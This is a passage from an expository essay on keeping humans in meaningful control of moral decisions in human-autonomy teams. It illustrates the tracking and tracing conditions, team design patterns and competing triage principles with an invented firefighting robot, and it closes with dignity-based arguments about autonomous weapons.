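# Keeping humans in control of moral decisions in human-autonomy teams

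## Human-autonomy teams and what moral control means

A human-autonomy team is one or more people sharing a task with one or more machines that can act without step-by-step orders. Researchers are developing such teams for firefighting, search and rescue, hospital care and combat, all of which involve choosing whom to help or protect first. Philosophers, engineers and lawyers disagree about how far people may hand such choices to a machine and what it takes to stay in control of them.

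In an invented case, four firefighters and a tracked robot arrive at a burning apartment building. The robot has a heat camera and a microphone, finds its own way through smoke and can drag an adult to the exit. Five people are still inside, and the crew chief expects the stairs to hold for about ten minutes, long enough to rescue perhaps three of them. The robot is the team's *agent*, the usual word for a team's machine member, whether robot, drone or software. The word does not imply moral standing. Wood (2026), a philosopher who writes mainly about autonomous weapons, thinks even "agent" credits such machines with too much, because they execute processes and do not properly decide anything.

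Wood follows military usage in distinguishing three positions a person can have towards a machine. A person can pass through all three with the same robot in ten minutes. The chief is *in the loop* if the robot finds a victim, sends her a picture and waits for her approval before it lifts anyone. She is *on the loop* if the robot picks a victim and starts work by itself while she watches a screen and can stop it. She is *off the loop* once the robot has gone down to the basement, out of radio range, and must rely on what she told it at the door until it comes back.

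These labels describe what a person can do, regardless of what she knows. A chief who approves a rescue after looking at a blurred heat image for two seconds is in the loop, and so is an operator who pushes a button by reflex whenever a light goes on. *Crisis Governance at the Joints* (Longo, 2026), a report on drone swarms in disaster response, concludes that having a human in the loop is not enough, and that people have to be able to understand what the system does, contest it and answer for it.

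### Technical and moral decisions

Most of the decisions the crew and the robot face are technical, such as which corridor to search first, whether a door is too hot to open, and how much battery to keep for the way back. Better information would settle each of these, at least in principle. A *moral decision* affects people's welfare or rights and cannot be settled by facts alone. Even if the chief knew exactly where all five victims were and how long each could last, she would still have to choose between a seventy-year-old man who is close to death and two children who are in less danger and easier to reach. Triage rules, which rank people for help when there isn't enough for everyone, can guide her, but whoever wrote them had to make a moral choice too.

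In *Designing for Meaningful Human Control in Military Human-Machine Teams*, van Diggelen, van den Bosch and colleagues (2023) use a wider definition, which counts any decision that affects human values, including privacy and freedom. By this definition, the choice of corridor is a moral decision from the start, because every minute of searching affects somebody's safety. The narrower definition is more useful for sorting the team's work, but the wider one includes moral decisions that are easy to overlook. Van Diggelen and colleagues also count deciding to do nothing or to pass the matter to someone else, so the chief makes a moral decision even when she leaves the choice to the robot.

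Technical decisions can become moral ones in the middle of a task. Suppose a robot takes the left-hand corridor because it is shorter, and then its microphone picks up a voice from the right. The choice of corridor is now a choice between people, although the route-planning software has not changed. Van Diggelen and colleagues give the example of a drone that surveys an area at low altitude, as planned, until civilians come into view. Choosing its altitude then means weighing a thorough inspection against their privacy. Scarcity can also turn a routine decision into a moral one. *Moral Decision Making in Human-Agent Teams* (van der Waa, Verdult and colleagues, 2021) describes a hospital simulation built to study triage. In it, sending a patient to intensive care is routine while beds are free but becomes a moral decision when two patients need the last one. Delay also matters morally there,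 because patients get worse while they wait.

It is also hard to tell when a machine makes a moral decision and when it only carries out one that a person has already made. Van Diggelen and colleagues compare a guided torpedo, which only carries out its crew's decision, with a naval mine that explodes at a certain acoustic signature and an unmanned vessel programmed to neutralise whatever it classifies as a threat. Each leaves more to the machine's interpretation than the one before. The chief's orders could vary in the same way, from "bring out the woman in room 12" through "bring out whoever is nearest" to "bring out whoever is in most danger". To follow the last order, the robot needs some measure of danger, and the people who wrote that measure, or chose the data behind it, have made part of the decision for her. Van Diggelen and colleagues concede that the line is not sharp and leave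 it to expert judgement. Yet their definition of meaningful human control depends on that line, because it requires people to make all the moral decisions and machines to make none.

People have *moral control* of a team when they determine its moral decisions, directly or through the machine, and are answerable for them. Control through the machine could include the chief's order at the basement door, but whether such an order is enough is one of the main points of disagreement.

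### From weapons to rescue

*Meaningful human control* is the standard term for control that is more than nominal, in which people understand the system, can shape what it does and can answer for it. Richard Moyes of Article 36, an NGO concerned with weapons, coined the phrase in 2013 while urging the British government to regulate weapons that select and attack targets on their own. A main motive was fear of an accountability gap, in which such a weapon kills the wrong people and nobody is responsible because nobody chose the target.

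The phrase "meaningful human control" spread faster than any definition of it. Horowitz and Scharre (2015), in *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems*, warned that it could end up as "a pleasant-sounding catchphrase" and proposed what it should require. They proposed that operators should make informed, conscious decisions about using a weapon, and should know enough about the target, the weapon and the context to be sure that the use is lawful. The makers should have designed and tested the weapon for effective control, and the operators should be properly trained.

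Other fields then took up the idea because road accidents and medical errors also kill people. *Many roads lead to Rome*, a 2022 interview study with physicians, uses it to discuss software that advises on treatment. *Realising Meaningful Human Control Over Automated Driving Systems*, also from 2022, applies it to cars, and Longo applies it to disaster response.

Weapons negotiators have meanwhile moved away from the phrase. Their expert group, which meets under a United Nations treaty called the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, came to prefer "context-appropriate human judgement and control", the wording in its *CCW GGE LAWS Rolling Text status 18 December 2025*. Wood suspects that some states found the older term too politicised, and doesn't think they rejected the idea behind it. Human Rights Watch's *Statement to CCW GGE Consultation on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2026)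 likewise treats the two terms as interchangeable. But the newer one can be read more loosely. According to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3*, the group's chair asked delegates in 2025 whether it allows people to exercise control before the system selects a target, as in the chief's situation at the basement door.

The wording has since shifted again. EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) reports that the expert group adopted its report by consensus on 4 September 2026. By then delegates were speaking of "control and human judgment", though Human Rights Watch (2026) had wanted the word "human" attached to both nouns. United Nations transcripts show that Greece preferred the earlier wording but accepted the new one, while Turkey said that it does not require constant direct human control at every phase of a weapon's use. In November the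 treaty's review conference failed to agree on a mandate to negotiate binding rules and gave the experts two more years of drafting. According to Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026), the Red Cross still calls for "meaningful human control".

### Guidance control

*Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) gives the most influential philosophical account of the term. It starts from the debate on free will and builds on compatibilism, the view that people can be responsible for their actions even though those actions have causes like everything else. For compatibilists, responsibility depends on the kind of process that led to the action. Other philosophers hold that people are responsible only if they have a special power to escape ordinary causes. On that view, responsibility might seem to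 disappear whenever a person lets a machine, which has no such power, make the decision.

John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza worked out a compatibilist theory of this sort in 1998. On their account, a person is responsible for an action if she has *guidance control* over it, which requires two things. First, the process behind her decision must respond to reasons, meaning that in a sufficiently broad range of circumstances she would recognise a strong reason to act otherwise and act on it. An agoraphobic man fails this condition if he sees someone in the street whom he could safely rescue and agrees that he ought to, but cannot leave the house. Second, the process must be her own. She must believe, on good grounds, that her choices affect the world and that others may fairly praise or blame her for them. Someone who knowingly settles an important matter by tossing a coin has made that process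 her own and cannot blame the coin. A victim of brainwashing fails this condition because someone else implanted the process she acts on.

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven then extend the decision-making process beyond the person's mind. When the chief uses a robot to rescue people, the process includes her, the radio, the screen and the robot's software. They apply to this whole system the conditions that Fischer and Ravizza apply to a mind. Responsiveness to reasons becomes the condition they call tracking, and ownership becomes tracing. They present both as necessary for meaningful human control.

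### Tracking

A system meets the *tracking* condition if it responds to the human moral reasons that are relevant in the circumstances. The word comes from Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge, on which a true belief counts as knowledge only if it would have been different had the facts been different. For the fire crew this gives a pair of tests, which have to hold across a reasonably wide range of situations:

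- If this victim were the one to help first by the crew's standards, the robot would put the victim first.
- If this victim were not the one to help first, the robot would not.

Good results in training do not show that a system passes. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven cite an image classifier that told wolves from huskies without error, but did so by responding to the snow in the background of most of the wolf pictures. A rescue robot could go wrong in the same way. If the dummies with the worst injuries lay on the floor in every drill, its software could learn to rank people by posture. In a burning building, the robot would then put a woman unconscious in an armchair last, though it would have put her first if she had slid to the floor in the same condition. The arrangement fails because the ranking follows posture when it should follow need.

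In an arrangement that meets the tracking condition, the robot estimates breathing and movement and ranks victims by a rule that the chief has set. The order changes when a victim stops moving. It changes again when the chief hears that the stairs will collapse sooner than she thought and decides to take the people within easy reach first. Tracking requires the system to adjust both to the facts and to people's reasons. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept imperfect tracking, allowing for systems that work with probabilities and leaving people to set a reasonable threshold of reliability for each purpose. People can also improve tracking by simplifying the system's surroundings, for example by giving automated cars separate lanes. A fire service could send its robot only into warehouses at night, where it would seldom find two victims at once.

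The condition does not specify whose reasons count. They may be the chief's, the designers', or those of the legislators who wrote the triage rules, so two people can accept the definition and still disagree about whether a given robot meets it. The reasons also do not have to be good. If a chief tells the robot to fetch the landlord first and it does, she has control of the robot, even though she is abusing that control.

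### Tracing

A drunk driver is in no state to control his car when he crashes, but we still hold him responsible because he chose to drink when he knew he would drive. Finding responsibility in an earlier choice like this is called tracing. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven extend the idea to cases involving several people and the machines they design and use. For example, a pilot whose aircraft has an automatic collision-avoidance system should check before take-off that it will let him do what he may need to do, and the designers should give him a system he can check.

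By their definition, a system meets the *tracing* condition if at least one person involved in its design or use understands, or is in a position to understand, what the system can do and what effects it may have. The same person must also understand, or be in a position to understand, that others may legitimately hold her to account for those effects.

Both have to be true of the same person, and an arrangement can fail here even when everyone means well. Suppose the robot's engineers know its heat camera cannot pick out people who lie behind hot metal, but they assume that rescues are the fire service's responsibility. The chief agrees, but a two-hour briefing has left her thinking the robot finds everyone. The robot reports the boiler room empty, the crew pulls out, and a caretaker dies behind the boiler. Nobody had both the engineers' knowledge and the chief's sense of responsibility.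 Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe a military version of this split, between programmers and commanders, and call the result a responsibility gap, meaning a harm for which no person can fairly be held responsible.

The arrangement meets the condition if the chief has drilled with the robot in smoke, knows about the hot metal, expects the families to hold her accountable for where she sends it, and has a firefighter look behind the boiler. Most of this work is training done before the alarm. She does not have to be watching when the robot lifts someone, so a machine that is off the loop can meet the condition.

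### Does responsibility require tracking?

Wood thinks tracking is too strict a requirement. He argues that people meaningfully control many devices that do not respond to moral reasons, such as thermostats, and that international law does not require a weapon to follow moral reasons or adjust to new moral information. Horowitz and Scharre had already observed that the laws of war bind people, who use weapons as tools. In Wood's view, a chief who sends the robot into the basement with the order "nearest first" controls it as long as she knows its limits and chose the order carefully. If she was careless, she controlled it badly and is to blame for that.

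Some of this dispute comes from an ambiguity in the word "system". Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven introduce tracking as a condition on the people, the interface and the machine together, and a crude robot with an attentive chief may well meet that condition. But when they discuss weapons, they fault the machines themselves for being unable to follow legal reasoning, and Wood criticizes this passage. Elsewhere they come close to Wood's position, accepting that a commander who knowingly uses an indiscriminate weapon in an unlawful attack satisfies both conditions, because the weapon serves her reasons, even though they are bad.

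The two accounts still differ over cases that nobody foresaw. If the robot is out of radio contact, for example, it might follow "nearest first" and bring out a man who could have walked, while an unconscious child lies ten metres further in. On Wood's account, the chief kept control and is responsible for her order. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven seem committed to saying that, if such mistakes are common enough, the system does not track her reasons and she never had meaningful control of it. Wood's answer is clearer about blame, but theirs is probably more useful to an engineer deciding how much the robot should be able to detect before anyone sends it in.

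### How to read a team design pattern

Tracking and tracing are conditions that a team's arrangement must meet, so designers need a way to write that arrangement down. A *team design pattern* is a reusable description of who does what in a team, who decides, and when members hand over work. Van der Waa and colleagues draw these patterns as small cartoons with a fixed set of symbols.

| Sign | Meaning |
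|---|---|
| Round figure, angular figure | A person, a machine |
| Block that a figure lifts | A task; two figures under one block do it jointly |
| Blue block, red block | A non-moral task, a moral task |
| Full heart | Moral values sufficient to resolve a moral decision; people always have one |
| Half heart | A machine's model of values that suffices only to recognise a moral decision |
| No heart | A machine without any explicit model of moral values |
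| Dashed arrow between figures | One observes the other |
| Solid arrow between phases | The next phase follows at once |
| Dashed arrow between phases | The next phase follows after days or longer |

In *decision support*, a machine with no moral competence gives advice and explains it, and the person makes every decision. For example, the robot proposes which victim to rescue and the chief chooses. In *dynamic task allocation*, decisions move between person and machine during the task. The machine has some moral competence. It makes the ordinary decisions, passes the moral ones to the person and explains the division, which the person can change. The robot would search by itself and call the chief when it found two people and could take only one. In *supervised autonomy*, the machine has full moral competence and makes the moral decisions too, while a person observes. Before the task, people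 go through *value elicitation*, a procedure for finding out their moral priorities so that the machine can apply them. They repeat it afterwards to correct what went wrong.

Van Diggelen and colleagues add a pattern in which a person lifts the red block during preparation, and the machine lifts only blue ones once the operation has begun. They call this prior control, as opposed to real-time control at the moment the problem arises. Prior control gives people more time to think than real-time control does, but they know less about the situation they are deciding about.

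A drawing cannot show whether an arrangement works. A full heart on an angular figure represents an assumption that the machine's model of human values is good enough, and van Diggelen and colleagues note that such machines are controversial and the technology is immature. A pattern that assigns the red block to the chief is of little use if she has four seconds to decide and doesn't know what is happening in the room.

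There are four competing views on how far people may delegate moral decisions to a machine. The strictest is that a person must make every moral decision at the moment it arises. The second is that people keep control if they decide in advance, through the instructions and limits they give the machine. The third is that the machine may handle routine decisions if it hands the morally sensitive ones to a person. The most permissive is that the machine may make even the morally sensitive decisions wherever it decides well enough.

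## Why choosing whom to save first is a moral choice

*Principles for allocation of scarce medical interventions* (Persad, Wertheimer and Emanuel, 2009) argues that no medical criterion for sharing out scarce treatment is free of values, though people sometimes talk as if "medical need" were. If medical facts alone decided whom to save first, the four views would have little to disagree about, and engineers would only have to build a machine that measured those facts accurately.

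### Three rooms

At another fire, the crew chief can reach only one of three rooms before the stairs collapse. Suppose she knows everyone's chances of survival, although no real chief would.

| | Room 1 | Room 2 | Room 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| People inside | A child | A woman of 75 | Two men of 45 |
| Chance of survival with rescue | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.9 each |
| Chance of survival without rescue | 0 | 0.3 | 0.55 each |
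| Gain per person | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.35 |
| Expected lives saved | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.7 |
| Years ahead of each survivor | 70 | 12 | 35 |
| Expected life-years saved | 28 | 7.2 | 24.5 |

The gain is how much a rescue raises one person's chance of survival, which for each man is 0.9 − 0.55 = 0.35. Rescuing both men therefore gains 0.7 expected lives, the highest total of the three rooms. Multiplying expected lives by the years each person has left gives expected life-years, and the child ranks first by this measure, with 0.4 × 70 = 28.

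A chief who helps the worst-off first goes to room 1, because the child there will certainly die without her. She also goes there if she wants to save the most years of life. If she wants to make the largest difference to a single person, she goes to room 2, and if she wants the most people to survive, she goes to room 3.

No amount of data can settle whether she should count life-years, though new facts can change whom a given principle puts first. If the child's chance of surviving with rescue fell below 0.35, for example, the men would come first on life-years too.

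### The rival principles

Hospital emergency rooms mostly treat the sickest first, and many people find this obviously right. Under that rule the chief would go to room 1, because the child there has no chance without the chief, while everyone else has some. But the rule ignores how likely a rescue is to succeed, so the chief would still go to room 1 if rescue gave the child only one chance in a hundred. Persad and colleagues add that how sick someone is today is an arbitrary basis for choosing when the shortage is permanent, because a patient with a slower disease may end up worse off. This second objection matters less in a fire, which is over in ten minutes.

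Saving the most lives doesn't require anyone to compare one life with another, but lives differ in ways that seem to matter. Persad and colleagues ask whether to save one 20-year-old who would live another 60 years or three 70-year-olds who would each live another ten, and they think the answer is unclear. Counting life-years favors the 20-year-old, on the plausible ground that if living longer is good, saving more years is better. This puts older people at a disadvantage. Even if the woman in room 2 were certain to die without rescue and certain to live with it, saving her would yield only twelve years, so no medical fact about her chances could put her ahead of the men.

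A lottery gives equal weight to everyone's wish to stay alive. It is also quick and hard to corrupt, and it needs almost no information. Persad and colleagues object that it ignores large differences, such as one person gaining 40 years and another gaining four months. In the three rooms, drawing lots would save 0.57 lives on average instead of 0.7, or about one fewer life in every seven or eight such fires. Equal chances of rescue would still leave very unequal chances of survival: 13 per cent for the child, 50 per cent for the woman and 67 per cent for each man.

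In practice, first come, first served favours people who are well informed and can get to the front of the queue, though it can seem as random as a lottery. A chief who went to whoever telephoned first would leave behind a child who had no phone. The rule does spare doctors from taking a ventilator away from one patient to give it to another.

Saving someone first because they are useful to others is easiest to defend when they can directly save lives. If one of the men in room 3 knew of a second staircase and could carry the child down it, few people would mind the chief getting him out first. This reason is harder to defend when usefulness is defined more broadly. In the 1960s, committees in Seattle allocated scarce dialysis machines partly by social worth, favouring parents and churchgoers. Critics objected that this put nonconformists like Henry David Thoreau at a disadvantage.

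Choosing by desert means ranking people by what they have done. Persad and colleagues find this plausible for former organ donors, who made a serious sacrifice, and perhaps for nurses whom the authorities ordered to care for contagious patients. But if one of the men in room 3 started the fire by smoking in bed, the chief would have only the time it takes to climb the stairs to establish this, decide how much blame the man deserved and let his blameless neighbour suffer for it.

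### Do the numbers count?

In *Should the Numbers Count?*, the philosopher Taurek (1977) denies that five deaths are worse than one, a principle most people would accept. He imagines having a supply of a drug and six people who will die without it. One of them, David, needs all of it, while the other five need only a fifth each.

Suppose the drug belongs to David. Taurek thinks David may keep it, and that anyone who told him five deaths would be worse than his own would have to say for whom. They would be worse for each of the five, but not for David. Taurek then argues that if David may put his own life first, someone else who owns the drug may give it to David. He also refuses to add different people's losses together. If five valuable objects were in one burning room and one was in another, he would save the five, because together they are worth more to him. But he cares about people because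 of what each of them stands to lose, and none of the five would lose more than David. If he had no personal tie to anyone involved, he would toss a coin, even with fifty people on one side.

In *Innumerate Ethics*, Parfit (1978) replies that David may save *himself*, but that this permission does not pass to a bystander who would lose nothing either way. Many of us think a man may save his own arm rather than a stranger's life. It hardly follows, Parfit argues, that a third person who loses nothing either way, and can save one stranger's life or another stranger's arm, may choose the arm. Taurek agrees that it does follow, which makes his argument harder to accept. Parfit also thinks losses to different people can be added up. Fifty headaches in one life can involve more suffering than one migraine, and "more" means the same when the headaches belong to fifty people. He grants that there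 is some case for giving David a chance, but thinks the five lives outweigh it because each person counts for one, so more people count for more.

*Ethical heuristics for pandemic allocation of ventilators across hospitals* uses an objection from Frances Kamm to support saving the most lives. The objection starts with a tie between two people, which the chief settles by tossing a coin. If she would still toss the coin after a third person joined one side, she would be acting as though the newcomer were not there, and it is hard to call that equal concern for the newcomer.

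Muñoz (2024), in *Each Counts for One*, thinks that neither side can win by appealing to equality. He compares rescue with voting. Under majority rule, the option with more votes wins, while under unanimity rule, every voter has a veto. Both rules treat voters as equals, because it makes no difference which voter holds which preference. But under majority rule, one extra vote also breaks a tie. Kamm's objection depends on that property, and Muñoz argues that equality alone does not require it. He also corrects a common reading of Taurek, who says that he *would* toss a coin, not that everyone must. Taurek's view also doesn't permit needless deaths, so a chief who reaches room 3 and can bring out both men may not leave with only one.

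The chief could also take a middle position. Lawlor (2006) argues in *Taurek, Numbers and Probabilities* that the number of people saved matters, but so does giving people a fair chance, so it may be right to toss a coin between saving a group of 1,000,000 and a group of 1,000,001.

Parfit seems right about permissions. In any case, a fire chief differs from the owner of a private drug because everyone in the building pays for her service. Residents who do not know which room they will be in when a fire starts each have a better chance of survival if she saves the larger number. But that argument is weaker for someone who lives alone and can guess that he will usually be the one person weighed against a larger group. Taurek thought it unfair to make such a person pay for a service that would always pass him over, and Parfit answered that the five should pay his share.

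### Combining the principles

Persad and colleagues conclude that no single principle is enough. They reject first come, first served and sickest first, even as parts of a larger system, because these principles let irrelevant facts decide. They keep lotteries, youngest first, most lives and prognosis, which are incomplete but can still be part of one. They allow usefulness to count only in public health emergencies.

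Persad and colleagues build the complete lives system from these, with the aim that as many people as possible live through all the stages of a life. It gives the best chances to people between about 15 and 40. Infants rank below adolescents because adolescents have received years of education and care and have plans that need a whole life to fulfil. Persad and colleagues answer the charge that this discriminates against the old by arguing that everyone who is 65 was once 25, whereas people do not pass from one race or sex to another as they age.

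In the three rooms, the system would favour a fifteen-year-old over a two-year-old, count a poor prognosis against either child, and count the men's number in their favour. It would give the chief no rule for balancing these considerations. Persad and colleagues describe it as "not an algorithm, but a framework", so an engineer who wanted a robot to apply it would have to choose the weights.

There is also no consensus from which the engineer could take them. *How to Fairly Allocate Scarce Medical Resources*, which compares the views of health professionals and lay people, notes that other writers dispute Persad and colleagues on many points. *The Fair Allocation of Scarce Medical Resources*, a survey in Jordan, asked 754 people which principle mattered most in allocating organs for transplant. Almost half chose sickest first, which Persad and colleagues reject, and under 3 per cent chose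 youngest first, which is central to their system. Groups also differed. Sickest first was the choice of 60 per cent of religion scholars but only 33 per cent of physicians, and the same share of physicians chose a combination of principles. The survey cannot show who is right, but it does show that a machine based on doctors' answers would differ from one based on the public's.

### How real rules take sides

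Emergency crews don't reopen this debate at every accident because they have rules to follow. Under START (Simple Triage and Rapid Treatment), a common method for mass accidents, a responder sorts people by colour in under a minute each. Anyone who can walk gets a green tag. Anyone who still isn't breathing after the responder opens their airway gets a black tag. People who breathe very fast, have poor circulation or cannot follow a simple command get a red tag, for immediate treatment, and the rest get a yellow one. On an ordinary day, a crew would try to revive the person with the black tag. Under START, they move on, abandoning the principle of treating the worst-off first for those in the worst condition, to save more people overall.

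SALT (sort, assess, lifesaving interventions, treatment or transport), a later method, makes the dependence on resources explicit. Its "expectant" category is for people who are alive but unlikely to survive with the resources available. The same injury can therefore be red after a car crash and expectant after an earthquake. Whether the child in room 1, with a chance of 0.4, counts as "likely to survive" depends on the threshold someone chooses.

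The Dutch "code black" protocol makes its values unusually explicit. The Royal Dutch Medical Association and the Federation of Medical Specialists drew it up in 2020 in case COVID-19 patients filled every intensive care bed in the country. If medical criteria leave too many candidates, doctors are to use non-medical ones in a fixed order. They first prefer patients who will need the bed only briefly, then health workers who ran a high risk of infection at work, then the younger generation, and finally they draw lots. Dutch hospitals never had to use these steps. Each step rests on a different principle. Short stays free beds to save more lives, health workers are thought to deserve priority for the risk they took, and choosing by age and drawing lots reflect two different ideas of fairness.

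Other countries disagreed about age in particular. *Systemising triage*, a comparison of COVID-19 guidelines, found that the intensive care society of Australia and New Zealand preferred younger patients who had lived through fewer stages of life, if their clinical priority was similar. Pakistan's bioethics committee specified five age ranges. Belgium's advisory committee and Spain's health ministry explicitly rejected preferring younger patients, and Spain's ministry said that doing so would violate equal human dignity.

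Germany's Federal Constitutional Court held in *The legislator must take effective measures* (2021) that parliament had violated the constitution by doing nothing to protect disabled people if intensive care ran short. Human Rights Watch (2022) reports that experts had told the judges that decisions about whom to treat are complex and involve considerations that can lead to discrimination. A heading in the German text, *Benachteiligungsrisiken von Menschen mit Behinderung in der Triage* (2021), mentions unconscious stereotyping. A doctor may believe she is judging only a patient's prognosis when she is also judging the worth of a life with a disability.

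Parliament responded in December 2022 with a rule that the Library of Congress describes in detail in *Germany* (2025). Doctors could consider only a patient's current and short-term probability of survival, not disability, age or frailty, and they could not take a ventilator from one patient to give it to another. Two experienced doctors had to examine the patients independently and agree. The rule takes a moral position as firmly as the Dutch protocol does, even though its criterion may sound purely medical. It excludes life-years, and the ban on moving ventilators protects whoever arrived first. If the fire chief ranked people by their short-term chance of survival with help, she would put the child last and have no way to choose between the other two rooms, where everyone has a chance of 0.9.

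In November 2025 the court declared the rule void. Doctors had complained that it infringed their freedom of conscience and their freedom to practise their profession. The judges dismissed the first claim as too general and upheld the second because the power to regulate triage belongs to the states, not the federal parliament. They therefore did not decide whether short-term survival was the right criterion. The Ärztekammer Bremen, a regional medical chamber, welcomed the ruling in *Ärztliche Therapiefreiheit hat einen hohen Stellenwert* (2025). The Deutscher Behindertenrat, an alliance of disability organisations, reported fears in *Entscheidung des Bundesverfassungsgerichts zu Triage-Regelungen ist ein fatales Signal* (2025) that protection would now depend on where a person lives. The duty to protect disabled people still stands, but the ruling was retroactive, so a hospital that had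 programmed the federal rule into its software would have been following a law that was void from the start.

In war, under Article 12 of the First Geneva Convention of 1949, only "urgent medical reasons" can give one wounded or sick soldier priority over another in treatment. A medic may not treat a lightly wounded officer of her own side before a dying enemy private. On its plain wording, the article also excludes ranking soldiers by how soon they can fight again, which was one of the criteria an American committee used to allocate scarce penicillin in the 1940s. The article settles a moral question by ruling out priority based on rank, nationality, usefulness or what a soldier deserves, but it does not define what makes a medical reason urgent when two people are dying and the one closer to death would benefit less from treatment.

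### Choices before anyone is ranked

All these rules apply to people rescuers have already found. *Using explanations to improve subjective experience of control* (Zhang, 2022) describes research on drones that search for victims after a disaster. Planners who want to find as many people as possible send the drones to the most densely populated districts first. If more young people live there and more old people live further out, the drones will find the young sooner, even though nobody gave the route planner any data on age.

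Designers also choose which facts a ranking can use. In Zhang's simulation, a rescue leader ranks five features before a robot goes in: age, gender, vital signs, difficulty of rescue and distance. The only options for gender are to prefer men or to prefer women, so a leader who thinks gender is irrelevant can only rank it last. A firefighter Zhang consulted objected to distance, because a nearby victim may still be behind a lot of rubble.

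The chief must also decide how much danger her crew should face. Suppose the floor outside room 3 is weak, and each of the two firefighters she would send has a 5 per cent chance of dying there. Together, that is 0.1 expected deaths. Subtracting this one for one lowers the room's total from 0.7 to 0.6, the same as room 2's, but whether to give firefighters' and residents' lives equal weight is a moral question. Firefighters accept risks that residents do not, but they will also be needed at the next fire. If a robot can do the job, sending it removes the risk to the crew and may reverse the order of the rooms.

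Sensors also affect who gets rescued, because they detect some people and miss others. A microphone can pick up a child who cries but not a woman who has fainted. Longo warns that people may have to be visible to the system to be eligible for rescue, and that disaster response may then overlook needs that are hard to measure. Better accuracy would not solve this, because even a perfect heat camera detects only heat.

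Drone triage brings many of these choices together. According to *Unmanned aerial vehicles in prehospital emergency care* (2026), a review, developers have already built START into software for medical drones. Álvarez-García, Cámara-Anguita and colleagues (2021), in *Development of the Aerial Remote Triage System using drones*, designed a protocol specifically for use from the air. The drone first broadcasts a message asking people who can walk to stand up and the others to make some movement. The operator then checks each person in a fixed order:

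1. Anyone with major bleeding is red.
2. Anyone else who can walk is green.
3. Anyone who cannot walk but responds to the message is yellow.
4. Anyone who seems unconscious but moves, breathes visibly or coughs is red.
5. Anyone who shows no sign of life is violet.

Even the order of the checks matters. START first checks whether a person can walk, so a man who is walking but bleeding heavily could initially be tagged green, whereas here he is tagged red.

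In the first version, the last category was black, as in other systems. After comments from colleagues at an international meeting, Álvarez-García and his team changed it to violet, because they did not consider it ethical to classify a person as dead from a distance. Violet means that the person is waiting for a responder to check them. There is also a practical reason for caution. When experts watched drone footage of a simulated emergency, only half of them thought it useful for seeing whether an unconscious person was breathing. Someone who breathes too faintly for the camera to detect would be classified as violet when they should be red.

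The experts did not reach the level of agreement the study required on the protocol itself. Only about 58 per cent accepted the order of the checks, and about two-thirds accepted violet for people without visible signs of life. Violet also has an asterisk where the other colours have a priority number, so when first responders arrive, they still have to decide whether to check a violet person, who may be dead, before treating a yellow one, who is certainly alive.

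### Does an agreed protocol make triage technical?

Someone could accept all of this and still argue that the moral questions are settled before an emergency begins. On this view, committees and parliaments make the moral choices when they agree on a protocol, and the crew or the machine then has only the technical task of applying it. There is a good deal of truth in this. A medic who gives a walking man a green tag is not weighing anything, and people who settle the rules in public, with time to think, will often decide better than an exhausted chief.

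But the protocol still involves a moral decision, made by the people who wrote it. Longo notes that the drone protocol contains judgements about who gets which chances before any supervisor acts. If a robot applies such a protocol, the chief has moral control only to the extent that she, or someone answerable for the team, chose those judgements or at least knows what they are.

Protocols also don't settle every case. In *Measuring meaningful human control in human–AI teaming*, Van den Bosch, Van Diggelen and colleagues (2025) imagine guidelines that put younger patients before older ones and fitter patients before unfit ones, and ask what a doctor should do with a fit older patient and an unfit younger one. Two yes-or-no criteria give four kinds of patient and six possible pairs, and the guidelines settle every pair except this one. Five such criteria give 32 kinds of patient and 496 pairs,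 and in 285 of those pairs each patient has priority on at least one criterion.

The committee could settle all of those pairs by ranking the criteria, as the Dutch protocol does, or by weighting them, but either would be a further moral decision. A strict ranking lets a small difference on the first criterion outweigh any differences on the criteria below it. With weights, someone has to decide how much fitness makes up for ten years of age.

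Finally, somebody has to decide when the protocol applies. The German rule covered only shortages caused at least partly by a communicable disease. If an earthquake had caused the same shortage of beds, with equally sick patients, doctors would have had to choose without the rule.

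## The case for a human decision every time

On the strictest of the four views, a robot may search, measure and advise, but a person must make every choice on which someone's life depends, at the moment it arises. The fire chief would decide each time which victim to help, even when the triage protocol gave a clear answer that the robot could apply faster. Most defenders of this view were writing about weapons. They appeal to the dignity of the person whose life is at stake, to the reasons behind a decision, and to a kind of judgement that rules cannot replace. The arguments from dignity and reasons would hold even if machines made fewer mistakes than people.

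### Dignity

The philosopher Peter Asaro argues in *On Banning Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2012) that the rights to life and due process forbid people to give a machine the power to initiate lethal force on its own, and that a person must establish that the force is legitimate "in each and every case". Christof Heyns, then the United Nations' investigator of unlawful killings, told the Human Rights Council in 2013 that machines should not have power over life and death because they have neither morality nor mortality. Robert Sparrow, in *Robots and Respect* (2016), starts from the idea that even enemies must acknowledge each other as persons. He argues that when a machine launches an attack, nobody has really decided to kill the victim.

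Put together, their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A decision to end someone's life respects that person only if whoever makes it understands what a life is to the one living it.
2. A machine has no life of its own and understands nothing of the kind.
3. So people who let a machine decide whom to kill fail to respect its victims, even if it picks the targets a careful soldier would have picked.

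Another philosopher, Susanne Burri, sees nothing disrespectful in a robot that attacks a soldier as programmed, just as there is nothing inconsiderate about a lion that hunts. But the complaint is against whoever sent the robot, who is like someone who lets a lion loose in a crowd and so shows the crowd very little respect.

Artillery is a harder case for the argument. A gun crew that shells a trench doesn't know who is in it. If respect requires somebody to consider each victim individually, most modern warfare fails that requirement, with or without autonomous weapons. If respect only requires somebody to decide knowingly that people in a certain place may die, a commander who launches an autonomous weapon there has done that too. Defenders of the argument need a standard between these two, and it is difficult to find one that prohibits autonomous weapons but allows artillery.

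### The right reasons

In *Autonomous Machines, Moral Judgment, and Acting for the Right Reasons* (2015), Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser imagine a racist who longs to kill people of a certain ethnic group. His country goes to war with them for a just cause, so he enlists, and he kills only people the laws of war allow him to kill. He makes no mistakes, yet most of us would rather send somebody else. We would also hesitate to send a soldier who hates nobody but to whom killing means nothing, and an autonomous weapon resembles that soldier.

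1. A life-and-death decision is morally sound in every respect only if whoever makes it acts for the right reasons.
2. A machine does not act for moral reasons, even when its choices match the ones those reasons support.
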